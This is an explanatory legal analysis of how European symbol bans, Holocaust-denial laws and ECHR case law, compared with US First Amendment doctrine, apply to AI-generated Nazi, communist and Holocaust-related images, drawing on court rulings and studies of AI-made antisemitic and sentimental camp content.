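The Swiss bill covers gestures and tattoos as well as objects, and it treats the internet and audiovisual media as public places, according to blue News' *Parliament May Vote on a Ban on Nazi Symbols* (2026). The government removed number codes such as 88 after the consultation because they are ambiguous. Its consultation draft, *Bundesgesetz über das Verbot des öffentlichen Verwendens von nationalsozialistischen Symbolen*, left out existing religious symbols that resemble Nazi ones. JNS's *Switzerland set to levy fines for public display of Nazi symbols* (2026) gives the fine as 200 francs, about $250.

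As of 30 October 2026, the legal committee of the lower house had approved the bill, but parliament had not yet taken a final decision, according to Blick's *La Suisse se dirige vers une interdiction formelle des symboles nazis* (2026). Until the bill becomes law, a Swiss teenager who posts an AI-generated swastika purely as a joke commits no symbol offence. Under the bill, the teenager would face a fine of 200 francs, while the maximum penalty in Germany is three years in prison.

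### A red star in Hungary and in Italy

Hungary's ban covered both Nazi and communist symbols. The country's Constitutional Court upheld it in 2000, reasoning that Hungarians had suffered under both dictatorships and that victims of both were still alive. Before the transition to democracy, the state had prosecuted people for fascist symbols and used the criminal law to protect communist ones. The judges considered this distinction unjustified and saw the joint ban as ending it.

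They also stressed that the law was narrow, since people could still make, buy, keep and import the symbols as long as they didn't distribute or publicly display them. On that reading, someone who generates a red-star poster at home doesn't break the law until they display it in public or hand out copies. Germany goes further and punishes making or stocking symbols for distribution.

In Italy, left-wing parties use the red star or the hammer and sickle as their emblem. A Budapest court noted this contrast in 2004 and asked the European Union's Court of Justice whether one member state may punish the use of a sign that another allows. The EU court answered in 2005 that it had no jurisdiction because the Hungarian ban fell outside EU law. An AI-generated picture of a red star over a factory could therefore be an election poster in Rome, while using it in Budapest could lead to a criminal fine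 under the wording in the table. The European Court of Human Rights records one such fine, of 120,000 forints plus 45,000 in costs, for wearing the red star and the hammer and sickle in public.

### Vajnai's red star

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ("the Court" below) sets the outer limits for all these bans. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Switzerland as well as the EU countries. Article 10 protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, for a legitimate aim such as preventing disorder, and only if the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". The state must show that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate. National authorities have some leeway, called the margin of appreciation, in judging that need.

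The leading case on symbols began on 21 February 2003, when Attila Vajnai wore a red star 5 cm across on his jacket while speaking at a lawful demonstration at the former site of a Karl Marx statue in Budapest. Vajnai was vice-president of the Workers' Party, a registered left-wing party. He took the star off when the police told him to, but a court still convicted him of using a totalitarian symbol. It put him on probation for a year and imposed no punishment.

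The Hungarian government argued that recent history had changed what the red star meant and that wearing it meant identifying with dictatorship. It asked the European Court of Human Rights to reject the complaint without examining it, as the Court had done with complaints about Nazi propaganda. The Convention allows this when people invoke its rights to destroy the rights of others. The Court refused because Vajnai had shown no contempt for the victims of communism and belonged to a lawful party.

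The judges decided unanimously that the conviction violated Article 10. They accepted that mass crimes under communism had discredited the star, but said it also still stood for the international workers' movement and for lawful parties in several countries. The Hungarian law did not distinguish between these meanings and treated every display as totalitarian propaganda unless an exception applied.

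Hungary also failed to show that the red star posed any danger. The country had been a stable democracy for almost two decades, nobody had produced evidence that a party might restore the dictatorship, and the government could not name any disturbance the star had caused. The Court called the victims' distress understandable but held that such feelings alone cannot set the limits of free expression.

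Hungarian courts were slow to follow the Strasbourg ruling. In September 2008 a regional court relied on it to acquit another defendant, but an appeal court reversed the acquittal in March 2010, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts. In June 2011 Hungary's Supreme Court held that the police had lawfully confiscated a red star from Vajnai on another occasion, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Vajnai v. Hungary* (2015). A Strasbourg ruling can find that a state has violated a person's rights, but it doesn't annul the national law. A provider that checked only the Strasbourg case law would have misjudged the risk to its Hungarian users for several years.

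### Fáber's striped flag

Károly Fáber's flag bore the Árpád stripes, a medieval heraldic pattern. It was not on Hungary's list of banned symbols, and a Hungarian statute named it among the country's historical banners. But the Arrow Cross, the Hungarian Nazi party that briefly held power during the Second World War, had used a similar flag, and the far right had taken up the stripes again.

On 9 May 2007 the Hungarian Socialist Party demonstrated in Budapest against racism and hatred, and the right-wing party Jobbik assembled nearby to oppose it. Fáber stood silently with his flag at the steps to the Danube embankment, where the Arrow Cross had murdered many Jews in 1944 and 1945. Police had orders not to tolerate the flag within 100 metres of the Socialists. Fáber refused to lower it or leave, so the police held him for six hours and fined him 50,000 forints, about €200.

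In *Case of Fáber v. Hungary* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation by six votes to one and awarded Fáber €1,500 in damages. The judges assumed that the flag had two meanings, as a historical banner and as a reminder of the Arrow Cross. Deciding which one applied required looking at where and when it was displayed. Fáber had threatened nobody, the demonstration had gone ahead, and the authorities hadn't shown that the flag made violence more likely. The court held that outrage alone did not create a pressing social need to restrict the flag, especially since Hungary had never outlawed it.

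The majority added, however, that displaying an ambiguous symbol at the site of a mass murder may, in some circumstances, express identification with the murderers. A state might then be entitled to step in, for example on a day of remembrance.

In her dissent, Judge Helen Keller thought that Fáber's case already met this description. She considered the flag's meaning clearly fascist at that place and time, noted that the police had restricted it only near the demonstrations, and thought national authorities were better placed than an international court to judge what it conveyed. Two of the six judges in the majority joined it reluctantly. They said they had done so mainly because they felt bound by the red-star cases, since a court that allows a left-wing symbol should also allow a right-wing one, and they asked the Court to reconsider its approach.

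### Nix's picture of Himmler

Hans Burkhard Nix, a blogger in Munich, was angry with the local employment office. It had asked his 18-year-old daughter for a school report and for her plans after school, and he believed that it wanted to push her into cheap labour because of her German-Nepalese origin. (The federal data protection commissioner later told her that the request for the report had been unlawful.)

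In March 2014 he wrote a post accusing a named official of offering "customised" integration into low-wage work. The post opened with a photograph of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, in uniform with a swastika armband. Beside the photograph, he quoted Himmler as saying that parents in occupied Eastern Europe who wanted a good education for their children had to apply to the SS and police.

A Munich court convicted him under section 86a and gave him a four-month suspended prison sentence for the picture. On appeal, this became a fine of €1,200 (120 daily rates of €10). The swastika on the armband was 0.7 cm across on the blog, which was large enough to count. The appeal judges disregarded a second swastika on a party badge because an ordinary observer couldn't have made it out.

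Nix relied on the Vajnai ruling and argued that the German courts should have looked at his posts as a whole. In *Nix v. Germany* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his complaint as manifestly ill-founded. It reasoned that states that lived through the Nazi horrors may have a special moral responsibility to distance themselves from them. It also found that, unlike the red star in Vajnai, a picture of Himmler in Nazi uniform could have no meaning other than Nazi ideology.

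The judges accepted that Nix hadn't meant to spread propaganda, incite violence or express hatred. They still let the conviction stand because a reader of the post couldn't tell what he meant. The text never mentioned racism, discrimination or his daughter's origin. It didn't explain the comparison with the SS, and it had no visible link to his other posts on the dispute. The German courts could therefore conclude that he had used Himmler as an "eye-catching device". His conviction about six weeks earlier, over a picture of Angela Merkel in Nazi uniform, also counted against him.

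### How much meaning and context count

For a sign with several meanings, the European Court of Human Rights expects the state to show that the particular display was dangerous, whereas in *Nix* the speaker had to make his opposition to Nazism obvious. The Court seems to have treated the cases differently because it saw a lawful use for the red star in politics and none for Himmler's uniform. The exceptions in the two countries' laws don't explain the difference, because Hungary exempted education, science and art much as Germany does. The Court did count Germany's further exemption for obvious opposition as an important safeguard, but that exemption couldn't have helped Vajnai, who wore the star because he believed in it.

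The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American law blog, criticises this as a double standard in which the Court weighs risk and context carefully for other political symbols but treats all uses of Nazi ones alike. The criticism is fair about risk, since nobody had to show that Nix's post endangered anyone. It is less fair about context, because the Court examined the post in some detail, though it considered only what a reader of that one post would have seen. A sentence under the photograph explaining the comparison might have changed the result, as the headline did in the Kiel case.

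In *Nix*, the Court relied heavily on Germany's history. Switzerland, which the Nazis never occupied, can't claim quite the same experience, so its government would probably have to rely more on the recent rise in antisemitic incidents to justify its ban. The small fine and the exclusion of ambiguous number codes should make the ban easier to defend as proportionate.

The rule about place and time is harder to apply to generated pictures. Fáber stood at the Danube steps in person, but someone with an image generator can depict the Árpád stripes there from home and post the picture on the anniversary of a massacre. The Court has said that a real site can change what a flag means, and a court could plausibly treat a depicted site the same way. A filter that only checks the flag against a list of banned symbols would allow the picture.

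## Holocaust-denial laws and when a picture breaks them

Section 130(3) of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to publicly approve of, deny or trivialise the Nazi genocide, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum for displaying a Nazi swastika under section 86a is three years. A picture can break section 130(3) without containing a banned symbol, but it must be capable of disturbing the public peace, which section 86a does not require.

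Other European countries, including France, Austria and Belgium, also punish Holocaust denial. German courts have ruled several times on whether a picture trivialises the Holocaust, mostly in cases where opponents of pandemic rules compared themselves with its victims.

### Approval, denial and trivialisation

Approving of the genocide means presenting it as right. Denial includes claiming that nobody was gassed at Auschwitz, or that it was only a labour camp. In *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2000), the BGH applied the section to an Australian who had put such claims on a foreign server that people in Germany could reach. The court treated such claims as an offence in Germany if they are capable of disturbing the peace there.

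Trivialisation is harder to define. In BGH (2025), the court defined it as playing the crimes down, glossing over them, obscuring their true weight or making light of how wrong they were. Playing down can be quantitative, as it would be in a chart that puts the number of dead at a tenth of the real figure. It can also be qualitative, presenting the genocide as a quite ordinary evil even if every figure is left unchanged.

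"Public peace" means that people live in general legal security and have good reason to trust that this will last. Prosecutors don't have to show that a post caused any trouble, but they need concrete reasons to fear that it could shake this trust, if only among the group it attacks. If someone denies or approves of the genocide, a court may infer this danger from the statement itself, but if they trivialise the genocide, the court must establish the danger separately. The Federal Constitutional Court drew this distinction in a 2018 decision, and the BayObLG has remarked that it can look questionable in individual cases.

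To disturb the public peace, a statement has to be capable of an effect such as inciting people to break the law, stirring up aggression, lowering inhibitions against violence or directly intimidating others. It isn't enough that the statement upsets people, gives an obviously false account of history or "poisons" the intellectual climate.

A German law that limits free speech normally has to be general, meaning it can't target a particular opinion. The Constitutional Court makes an exception for laws against propaganda that endorses Nazi rule, because the history of that rule shaped the identity of the post-war state.

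Other atrocities come under a newer and milder provision, section 130(5), which parliament adopted in October 2022. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes in general. The maximum sentence is three years, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2022), and trivialisation is an offence only if it is gross. An English text of the code on Legislationline, a legislation database, notes that an act of December 2022 implemented a 2008 European Union framework decision. If someone posts an AI-generated picture to deny the genocide in Rwanda, a German court would have to judge it under section 130(5), because section 130(3) covers only crimes committed under Nazi rule.

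### How a picture makes a claim

The BGH applies the same rules of interpretation to pictures as to sentences. The trial court must determine how a reasonable, unprejudiced audience would understand the picture. Neither the private intention of the person who posted it nor the reaction of someone who feels attacked settles the question. The court considers the caption and the circumstances and discards far-fetched readings. If a reading that breaks no law remains plausible, the court must adopt it.

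The last rule means that ambiguity helps the defendant under section 130(3), because there is no offence unless the court finds a punishable claim in the picture. Under section 86a, by contrast, ambiguity counted against the man who shared the EU dress.

This makes the caption very important. A generated photograph of well-fed prisoners laughing in a camp yard might be a still for a film, a test of what the generator will draw, or an attempt to show that the camps were harmless. A caption such as "what your teacher never showed you" would make the last of these much more likely.

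### "Vaccination sets you free"

The closest precedents for a generated image are cases about pictures of a concentration camp gate. The gate at Auschwitz carried the slogan "Arbeit macht frei" ("Work sets you free"), and during the Covid-19 pandemic people circulated drawings in which it read "Impfen macht frei" ("Vaccination sets you free"). Courts in Baden-Baden and Freiburg punished people over such pictures in the spring of 2021, according to *Ungeimpft-Stern als Herausforderung für die Justiz* (Schwarz, 2024).

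In November 2020 a man posted a two-part picture on his public Facebook account. The lower half showed the original gate. The upper half was a drawing of a similar gate with the new slogan, flanked by two men in black uniforms holding giant syringes. He added the comment "Alles schon mal dagewesen" ("It's all happened before"). At least 52 people liked the post within nine days.

A Munich court convicted him, and BayObLG's *Volksverhetzung in Form des Verharmlosens durch Darstellung eines KZ-Eingangstors mit dem Schriftzug* (2023) upholds the conviction. The judgment shows how judges can get from a drawing to a claim about history:

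1. The gate of Auschwitz inevitably refers to what happened behind it, which was mass murder.
2. The syringes and the slogan refer to the pandemic rules that people expected, and the uniformed men suggest that the state would enforce vaccination in camps.
3. The comment tells the viewer that the two are essentially the same.
4. If the two are the same, the genocide was no worse than what unvaccinated people faced.

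The fourth step is the contentious one. The man said he had wanted to protest against the treatment of the unvaccinated, and the judges accepted that this was his main purpose. On that reading, he had exaggerated his own suffering without saying anything about the victims of the camps. The judges agreed that a tasteless exaggeration isn't a crime in itself, even one about the Holocaust. But the hardships he meant were things like being unable to fly on holiday or go to events. The judges said that he made industrial killing look less serious by equating it with these hardships, and that in this case they couldn't separate the exaggeration from the belittling.

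They also pointed out that the original slogan was a cynical euphemism for what the prisoners suffered. In their view, the new one hid the real extent of the crime in much the same way.

The BGH case concerned a similar picture from April 2020, when there was no vaccine. The guards' syringes contained green liquid, and two flower-decorated portraits, of a caricatured Chinese man and Bill Gates, hung inside the camp. The caption called the scene the punchline of the "corona joke". A court in Cologne fined the man who posted the picture €4,000 (80 daily rates of €50), and the BGH let the conviction stand on 4 February 2025.

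The Cologne court found a danger to the public peace mainly because of how opponents of vaccination might react. If they believed the state was about to treat them as the Nazis had treated the Jews, they could feel entitled to resist, violently if necessary. The court added that the picture could frighten Holocaust survivors and victims' descendants in Germany, because public recognition of how serious the crime was helps protect them from antisemitic attacks. The BGH accepted both grounds and also noted that the portrait of Gates passed on a conspiracy myth about a rich Jewish elite.

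Case notes followed, including *Corona-Kritiker auf Abwegen* (2025), which sums up the decision as a rule that nobody may reduce the Holocaust to an object of comparison, even though the pandemic measures interfered considerably with people's rights. In *Übertriebene, absurde Politsatiren als Volksverhetzung bestrafen?*, Hörnle (2025) asks whether exaggerated, absurd political satire should count as incitement.

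The summary in *Corona-Kritiker auf Abwegen* seems a little too broad. The BGH only checks whether the trial court's reading of a picture was tenable and free of legal error, and it tied its conclusion to the reasons given in this case. Another trial court might read a similar picture more generously, and the BGH might well have to accept that reading.

One objection to this reasoning is that somebody who compares vaccination with Auschwitz must think Auschwitz was terrible, or the comparison would have no force. The regional court in Kiel used much the same argument to acquit in the case about the SA and Antifa. The best reply is probably that a person can think Auschwitz was terrible and still lead others to badly underestimate it. This is convincing for a drawing that puts holiday flights next to a death camp. But applying it to every Nazi comparison would criminalize a great deal of ordinary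 political abuse, which is presumably why the courts insist on examining other possible meanings first.

### The yellow star

The same argument has been less successful against people who used the yellow star. From September 1941 the Nazis forced almost all Jews in Germany to wear one, marked "Jude" ("Jew"). Some opponents of vaccination copied the star with the word "Ungeimpft" ("Unvaccinated"). A court in Würzburg treated such a star as incitement in 2022, but a court in Aachen decided the opposite three months later.

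In July 2021, a soldier added the star and the words "Masks off for everyone!" to his Facebook profile picture. He had come to hate needles after a medical procedure on his wife led to the stillbirth of their son. A regional court gave him a warning and a suspended fine of €600. On 3 February 2025, one day before the BGH decided the gate case, the BayObLG set aside the regional court's ruling and ordered a new hearing.

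BayObLG's *Verwendung eines sog. Judensterns im Zusammenhang mit der Corona-Impfproblematik* (2025) accepts that the star can remind people of the genocide and that using it can be an offence. But section 130(3) doesn't forbid a symbol of persecution as such, and the regional court had considered only one interpretation. It should have asked whether the soldier had merely exaggerated his own situation, because free speech in principle protects even tasteless and hysterical exaggeration.

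The star differs from the gate partly in what it refers to. The gate stands almost only for mass murder. The star also stands for the years of exclusion before the murders, so someone who wears it may be comparing himself with people whom the state shut out of public life. Elisa Hoven and her co-author Obert, whom the BayObLG cites in its 2023 ruling, make roughly this distinction. They would separate exaggeration from belittling in the case of the star, but would probably accept punishment for the gate.

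A second post by the same soldier fits this explanation. It was a collage of Hitler and Karl Lauterbach, who was about to become health minister. The text beside Hitler gave the year 1935 and said that Jews should be allowed only into their workplaces, food shops and pharmacies. The text beside Lauterbach gave the year 2021 and said the same about the unvaccinated. The soldier commented that nobody had learned anything. The regional court acquitted him because he had compared one set of access rules with another and had not played down the murders. It also thought his opposition to Hitler was obvious at first sight, so the collage did not break section 86a. The prosecution challenged this but submitted its detailed reasons too late, so the BayObLG never ruled on the collage.

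An earlier star bore the letters "AfD" and suggested that Germans were persecuting the far-right party as the Nazis had persecuted the Jews. The BayObLG treated it as trivialisation in 2020, and the Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint. In July 2022 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a further complaint. It saw the star as an attack on the honour of the victims, the survivors, their families and Jews living in Germany today.

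In the red-star case, the distress of communism's victims wasn't enough to justify a conviction. The reasoning on the AfD star gave much more weight to the injury to Holocaust victims and their families.

### Fabricated proof

A generated picture most clearly breaks these laws when someone passes it off as real evidence that the camps were harmless. Suppose a user generates a grainy photograph of prisoners beside a swimming pool at Auschwitz and posts it publicly with the claim that the gas chambers are a myth. The text and the picture together deny the genocide. A court may infer the danger to the public peace from the denial itself, so the prosecution doesn't need to show that political debate was already inflamed.

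A fake document, such as a generated page from a camp register showing very few deaths or an invented newspaper cutting, can be used to make the same kind of claim as a fake photograph. Labelling a picture "AI-generated" would weaken it as proof, but the user would still be denying the genocide if the caption said that such scenes had really taken place.

If a picture has no caption, whether it breaks the law depends largely on where it appears. It is hard to read innocently on an account devoted to denying the Holocaust, but if the account is full of surreal generated holiday scenes, a court would have to seriously consider that the user might not have meant to make a statement about history. As with the symbol ban, the user doesn't commit this offence if the picture stays in a private conversation with the generator.

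### Mocking memes

Mockery seems to be more common than fabricated proof, at least in the one collection of such AI-generated material that covers several platforms. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, gathered 307 antisemitic posts made with AI and published between January 2025 and February 2026. Its report *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) classes 21.5% of them, about 66 posts, as Holocaust-related hate speech. These posts more often ridiculed the Holocaust than denied it outright.

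One example is a Disney- or Pixar-style film trailer showing Jewish children in a concentration camp. *Antisemitic AI Videos Target Children With Disney-Pixar Style to Push Holocaust Denial* (Swindle, 2026) describes such videos as a way to reach young people. The word "denial" in the title may not apply in the legal sense, because presenting the camp as the setting for a cheerful adventure doesn't necessarily amount to denying that the murders happened. A prosecutor would more naturally call it trivialisation and would then have to prove the danger to the public peace separately.

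The definition of trivialisation is certainly broad enough to include such memes. It covers disguised contempt as well as open agitation, and jokes that treat the murder of children as entertainment make light of how wrong it was. A humorous tone is not a defence in itself, as the case of the man with the "punchline" caption shows.

The public-peace requirement is harder to meet. In the gate cases, the courts could point to a heated dispute and to people who might turn violent because they saw themselves as victims. A cartoon about a camp contains no call to resist, so the prosecution would have to argue that it lowers inhibitions against attacking Jews or intimidates survivors and their families. The BGH accepted this argument in 2025, but the Cologne court had used it only as an additional reason. A meme that mocks the dead and invites hatred of living Jews would be easier to prosecute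 than one that is merely callous.

CyberWell's figures are a poor measure of how common any of this is. The organisation used keywords and automatic detection tools to find posts, and analysts then confirmed that each one was antisemitic and AI-generated. The collection is therefore limited to what this search could find, nearly all of it in English, and leaves out private groups and pictures that users never posted. It also includes songs and videos as well as still pictures. One song about bombing Tel Aviv accounts for a considerable share of the posts, and a single Instagram account received 18.59% of all the views.

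The organisation also judged the posts by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, to which it added two categories. Section 130(3) uses a different test, so the count of 66 Holocaust-related posts isn't a count of offences.

Platforms had taken down 63.5% of the whole collection, and 87.3% of the posts that glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews. The removal rate was 88.2% on TikTok and 67% on the Meta platforms, but only 28.1% on YouTube and 20% on X. The figure for X represents roughly five removals out of about 25 posts. Mockery of the Holocaust was among the material that most often stayed up on Meta and YouTube. This suggests that moderators or their software recognise a call to violence more easily than a joke about a camp, though CyberWell doesn't give a separate removal rate for the Holocaust posts.

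### Sentimental camp scenes

Most of the AI-generated concentration camp pictures that worry German historians show scenes such as children crying behind barbed wire or prisoners embracing the soldiers who have just freed them. These pictures are not evidence of anything, but they are not jokes either. One Facebook post about Dachau, "The Blanket of Strangers", illustrated a touching story with an AI-generated photograph. The historian Iris Groschek told the news agency AFP that early examples appeared in the spring of 2025 and that some pages were publishing one a minute by the end of that year (CBS News, 2026).

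The most detailed count comes from the Neuengamme concentration camp memorial in Hamburg. Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* examined 50 pictures and 50 videos, all AI-generated, that 60 Facebook accounts posted between June and August 2026. "AI slop" is a colloquial name for mass-produced AI-generated material. The study's categories overlap because one post can show several things.

| What the posts show | Share of the 100 posts |
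|---|---|
| Prisoners in striped clothing | 81% |
| Barbed wire or fences | 69% |
| Perpetrators | 41% |
| Solidarity among prisoners | 33% |
| Grateful prisoners at liberation | 28% |
| A focus on child or teenage prisoners | 24% |
| Dead or badly injured prisoners | 11% |

Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they trivialise it. They tell hopeful stories about shared bread and heroic rescuers, often with little respect for the facts or for the real people whose stories they borrow. None of them went truly viral, and the median post had 115 likes. Possin sees the problem in the number of posts. He started by searching for Neuengamme, then added posts that Facebook suggested, and limited how many he took from any one account. He therefore presents the results as a snapshot, and the proportions may be different for Facebook as a whole.

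These scenes are false, but section 130(3) doesn't punish falsehood alone. Posting a picture of two prisoners sharing a blanket doesn't amount to claiming that the camp was bearable or that nobody died there. The scene usually depends on the opposite being true, since the gesture would mean little if the prisoners weren't in terrible danger. Thousands of pictures with so few dead people in them arguably obscure, over time, how grave the crime was. But a court judges one person's post. It has to prefer a lawful reading that it can't rule out, and here that reading is also the obvious one.

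The public-peace condition would be another obstacle. A sentimental story about liberation stirs emotion, but it gives nobody a reason to attack Jews or defy the state. The Constitutional Court has also said that a false account of history doesn't disturb the peace merely because it offends people who know it is false.

Some invented scenes come closer to an offence. A post that shows SS guards as kind-hearted heroes, with a caption saying that prisoners remembered them with affection, plays down what the guards did. The risk grows if the account publishes many such stories and never mentions the killing.

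The symbol ban may be a more realistic legal risk for the sentimental posts than the denial laws. Perpetrators appear in 41 of the 100, and image generators readily add insignia to uniforms. Section 86a could apply to a clearly visible SS rune or Nazi swastika even if the story is sympathetic to the prisoners. The social-adequacy clause would hardly protect an account that invents camp scenes for advertising money.

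### The memorials' letter

On 13 January 2026, German memorial sites and archives published an open letter to social media platforms. A network of digital historians had drafted it, and the first signatories included the memorials at Dachau, Buchenwald and Bergen-Belsen, the Jewish Museum Berlin and the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on victims of Nazi persecution. The signatories blame much of the invented material on "content farms" that use the Holocaust to earn money from clicks. They say others use invented pictures to blur historical facts, swap the roles of victim and perpetrator or spread revisionist stories.

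The signatories asked the platforms to do five things, which Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) sets out:

- act against generated material that distorts history without waiting for users to report it
- let users report such material as misinformation
- exclude the accounts that spread it from every programme that pays for content
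- label all AI-generated material, and remove it if the label is missing
- work with memorials, archives and experts to improve the detection of false material about the Holocaust

The German government also demanded that platforms stop the spread of the fake images, according to CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*.

The signatories say in their letter that the pictures trivialise history, which sounds like an accusation under section 130(3), but they asked for no prosecutions. Their demands make sense because most of the pictures are probably legal. A platform can stop paying an account for invented stories about Dachau without deciding whether the owner has committed a crime. The third demand looks the most promising against content farms, since it removes their reason for posting, but it would do little about people who distort history out of conviction.

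AI labels were still patchy in the summer of 2026. Meta had labelled 52% of the pictures in Possin's sample as AI-generated, but only 16% of the videos. Neither Meta nor the posting account had labelled 56% of all the posts. In comments on a fifth of the posts, users pointed out that AI had been involved.

### Honest reconstructions

The memorials don't object to every generated picture. Their letter accepts that AI can be useful in historical education and asks for ethical standards.

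Suppose a memorial site generates a view of a demolished barrack from survivors' drawings, explains which parts are guesswork and labels the result. The picture isn't trivialisation, because it doesn't make the crime look smaller. A wrong number of bunks wouldn't change that, because an honest mistake about a detail doesn't obscure what happened. If the reconstruction includes Nazi flags or SS insignia, the teaching exemption should cover them.

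The picture may cause problems once somebody copies it without its explanation. The letter warns that users increasingly doubt authentic documents, and a reconstruction that circulates as a real photograph could add to that doubt when someone exposes it as a reconstruction. A denier might then post it as evidence that the genuine photographs are forgeries too. Section 130(3) could apply to that post, even though the memorial published the same picture lawfully, because the denier would have added the claim that the genocide was faked.

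## Why the United States protects most of the same images

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds states and towns as well as Congress, and it covers flags, armbands and pictures that express a view. Courts are especially hostile to laws that punish a *viewpoint* by letting people argue one side of a question but not the other.

If an American state copied section 86a, including the exemption for obvious opposition to Nazism, a user could post a generated swastika with a red bar across it, but not the same swastika without the bar. The exemption protects free expression in Germany, but in the United States it would make the law easier to strike down, because the state would be deciding which opinion of Nazism people may express with the symbol. Dropping the exemption wouldn't save the law, because it would still single out one symbol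 for its message.

The rule against punishing viewpoints also applies outside criminal law. In Matal v. Tam, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering trademarks that "disparage" people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols, according to *National Socialist Party of America et al. v. Village of Skokie*, a case page from the American free-speech group FIRE. The government therefore can't refuse to register an AI-generated logo merely because it insults somebody.

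### The Nazi march in Skokie

The best-known American dispute over the swastika began in 1977 in Skokie, a Chicago suburb with a large Jewish population that included perhaps several thousand Holocaust survivors. The National Socialist Party of America, a small group whose leader called it a Nazi party, announced a march in front of the Village Hall. Its members wore swastikas and uniforms modelled on those of the German Nazis.

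A county court barred the group from parading in uniform or displaying the swastika in the village. The Illinois courts refused to suspend this order during the appeal, and the US Supreme Court reversed that refusal in June 1977. The Illinois Supreme Court later lifted the ban because it reluctantly decided that the swastika didn't count as "fighting words" (insults likely to provoke immediate violence), according to the Jack Miller Center's *National Socialist Party of America v. Skokie*. Residents would have to avoid the symbol if they could do so without unreasonable inconvenience.

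Meanwhile the village had passed three ordinances. One required organisers of large demonstrations to get a permit and $350,000 of insurance, and another banned political parties from demonstrating in military-style uniforms. The third, the closest to a European law, punished anyone who intentionally spread material that "promotes and incites hatred" on grounds of race, national origin or religion, including symbolic signs and clothing. The maximum penalty was six months in jail.

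The party applied to march for half an hour on 4 July 1977, with 30 to 50 people walking in single file and no speeches or leaflets. The village refused. A federal court ruled against the ordinances, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling in *Collin v. Smith* (1978). One judge dissented in part, mainly because he would have kept the insurance requirement.

The village offered four justifications for the hatred ordinance, and the Seventh Circuit rejected all of them:

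- The village called the Nazi message a set of worthless false statements. The judges replied that a swastika expresses at most an ideology, and that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea".
- It relied on Beauharnais v. Illinois, a 1952 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for promoting racial hatred. The judges read that decision as depending on a risk of violence, which the village said it didn't expect. They also doubted that the decision was still good law.
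- It argued that racist material would undermine its fair-housing policy. The judges answered that undermining a government's policy is one of the purposes of free speech.
- It wanted to spare survivors psychological harm. The judges accepted that many residents would be deeply disturbed, but they could find no principle that separated this distress from the anger that other unpopular speech causes.

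The court noted that residents could stay away from the Village Hall for 30 minutes on a Sunday afternoon. It is harder to avoid a picture that an algorithm puts in someone's feed. But the court would protect unwilling viewers only if the speech entered their home or they couldn't practically escape it, and someone who can scroll past or block an account would have trouble meeting that test.

The judges also worried that officials could conceivably use the ordinance against *The Merchant of Venice*. A theatre that generates a poster of Shylock in the style of a 19th-century production would face the same risk under a law against images that promote hatred.

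The party got its permit but held its rallies in Chicago instead, where large hostile crowds shouted the demonstrators down, according to EBSCO's *Skokie, Illinois, Nazi march*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the village's appeal in October 1978.

### A law against Holocaust denial

The Skokie ruling applies less clearly to Holocaust denial. Unlike a swastika, the fabricated photograph of a swimming pool at Auschwitz conveys a factual claim, and the Supreme Court has said that false statements of fact have no constitutional value in themselves.

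The Supreme Court has protected many false statements. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), it overturned a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over an advertisement with factual errors about him. The Court reasoned that errors are inevitable in free debate and that speech needs "breathing space" (Tone, 2026, *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*). If the threat of large damages can deter people from making true statements as well as false ones, the threat of prison can too.

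A denial law would also discriminate by viewpoint, because it would punish someone whose generated chart puts the number of dead far too low but not someone whose chart puts it far too high. To defend the law, a state could cite Beauharnais, the precedent on racial hatred, since Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in 1978 that the Supreme Court had never formally overturned it. The state would still have to overcome the Seventh Circuit's reading of that case, so the law would very probably fail.

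A living person harmed by a false picture is in a stronger position. If someone fabricates a photograph of a named survivor laughing with guards and posts it as proof that she lied about the camp, she may be able to sue for defamation. Her suit would protect her own reputation, whereas a denial law protects the historical record and the dignity of a whole group.

### What remains punishable

A picture loses its protection when someone uses it to incite immediate violence. The Seventh Circuit reads the leading case, Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), as allowing the government to forbid a message only when it creates an imminent danger of serious harm. A generated poster that glorifies Hitler falls well short of that standard. The same poster might well be incitement if it carried the words "burn it down now" and someone handed it to an angry crowd outside a synagogue. Germany's section 86a, by contrast,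 requires no proof of danger in the individual case.

True threats are also punishable. If someone sends a rabbi an AI-generated picture of her front door with a swastika on it and the message "tomorrow night", a prosecutor can charge the sender with making a threat. The swastika makes the threat more frightening, but the prosecution can succeed without a law banning the symbol.

States can also act against displays meant to intimidate. The statute in Virginia v. Black, for example, applied to people who burned a cross with intent to intimidate. That intent distinguishes such a display from a march. A man who prints an AI-generated swastika and tapes it to a Jewish neighbour's door is probably trying to frighten that neighbour, while the same print on his own wall may only express his opinion. If he sprays the symbol on the neighbour's garage, ordinary trespass and property damage laws apply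 whatever it means.

The Skokie judges did not decide whether individual residents could sue the marchers for severe emotional distress. They held that even if such a claim could succeed, the village couldn't make the march a crime in anticipation of that harm.

### A provider's right to refuse

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A provider can therefore refuse to draw any swastika, even for a museum, without violating it.

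The provider may also have a constitutional right to refuse. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court considered how social media companies select and arrange their users' posts. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) reads the decision as confirming a right of editorial control, and argues that this right covers an AI company's choice of training data, the goals it sets for a model and the limits on what the model will produce. On his view, a state law that forced a provider to draw Nazi symbols on request would be unconstitutional.

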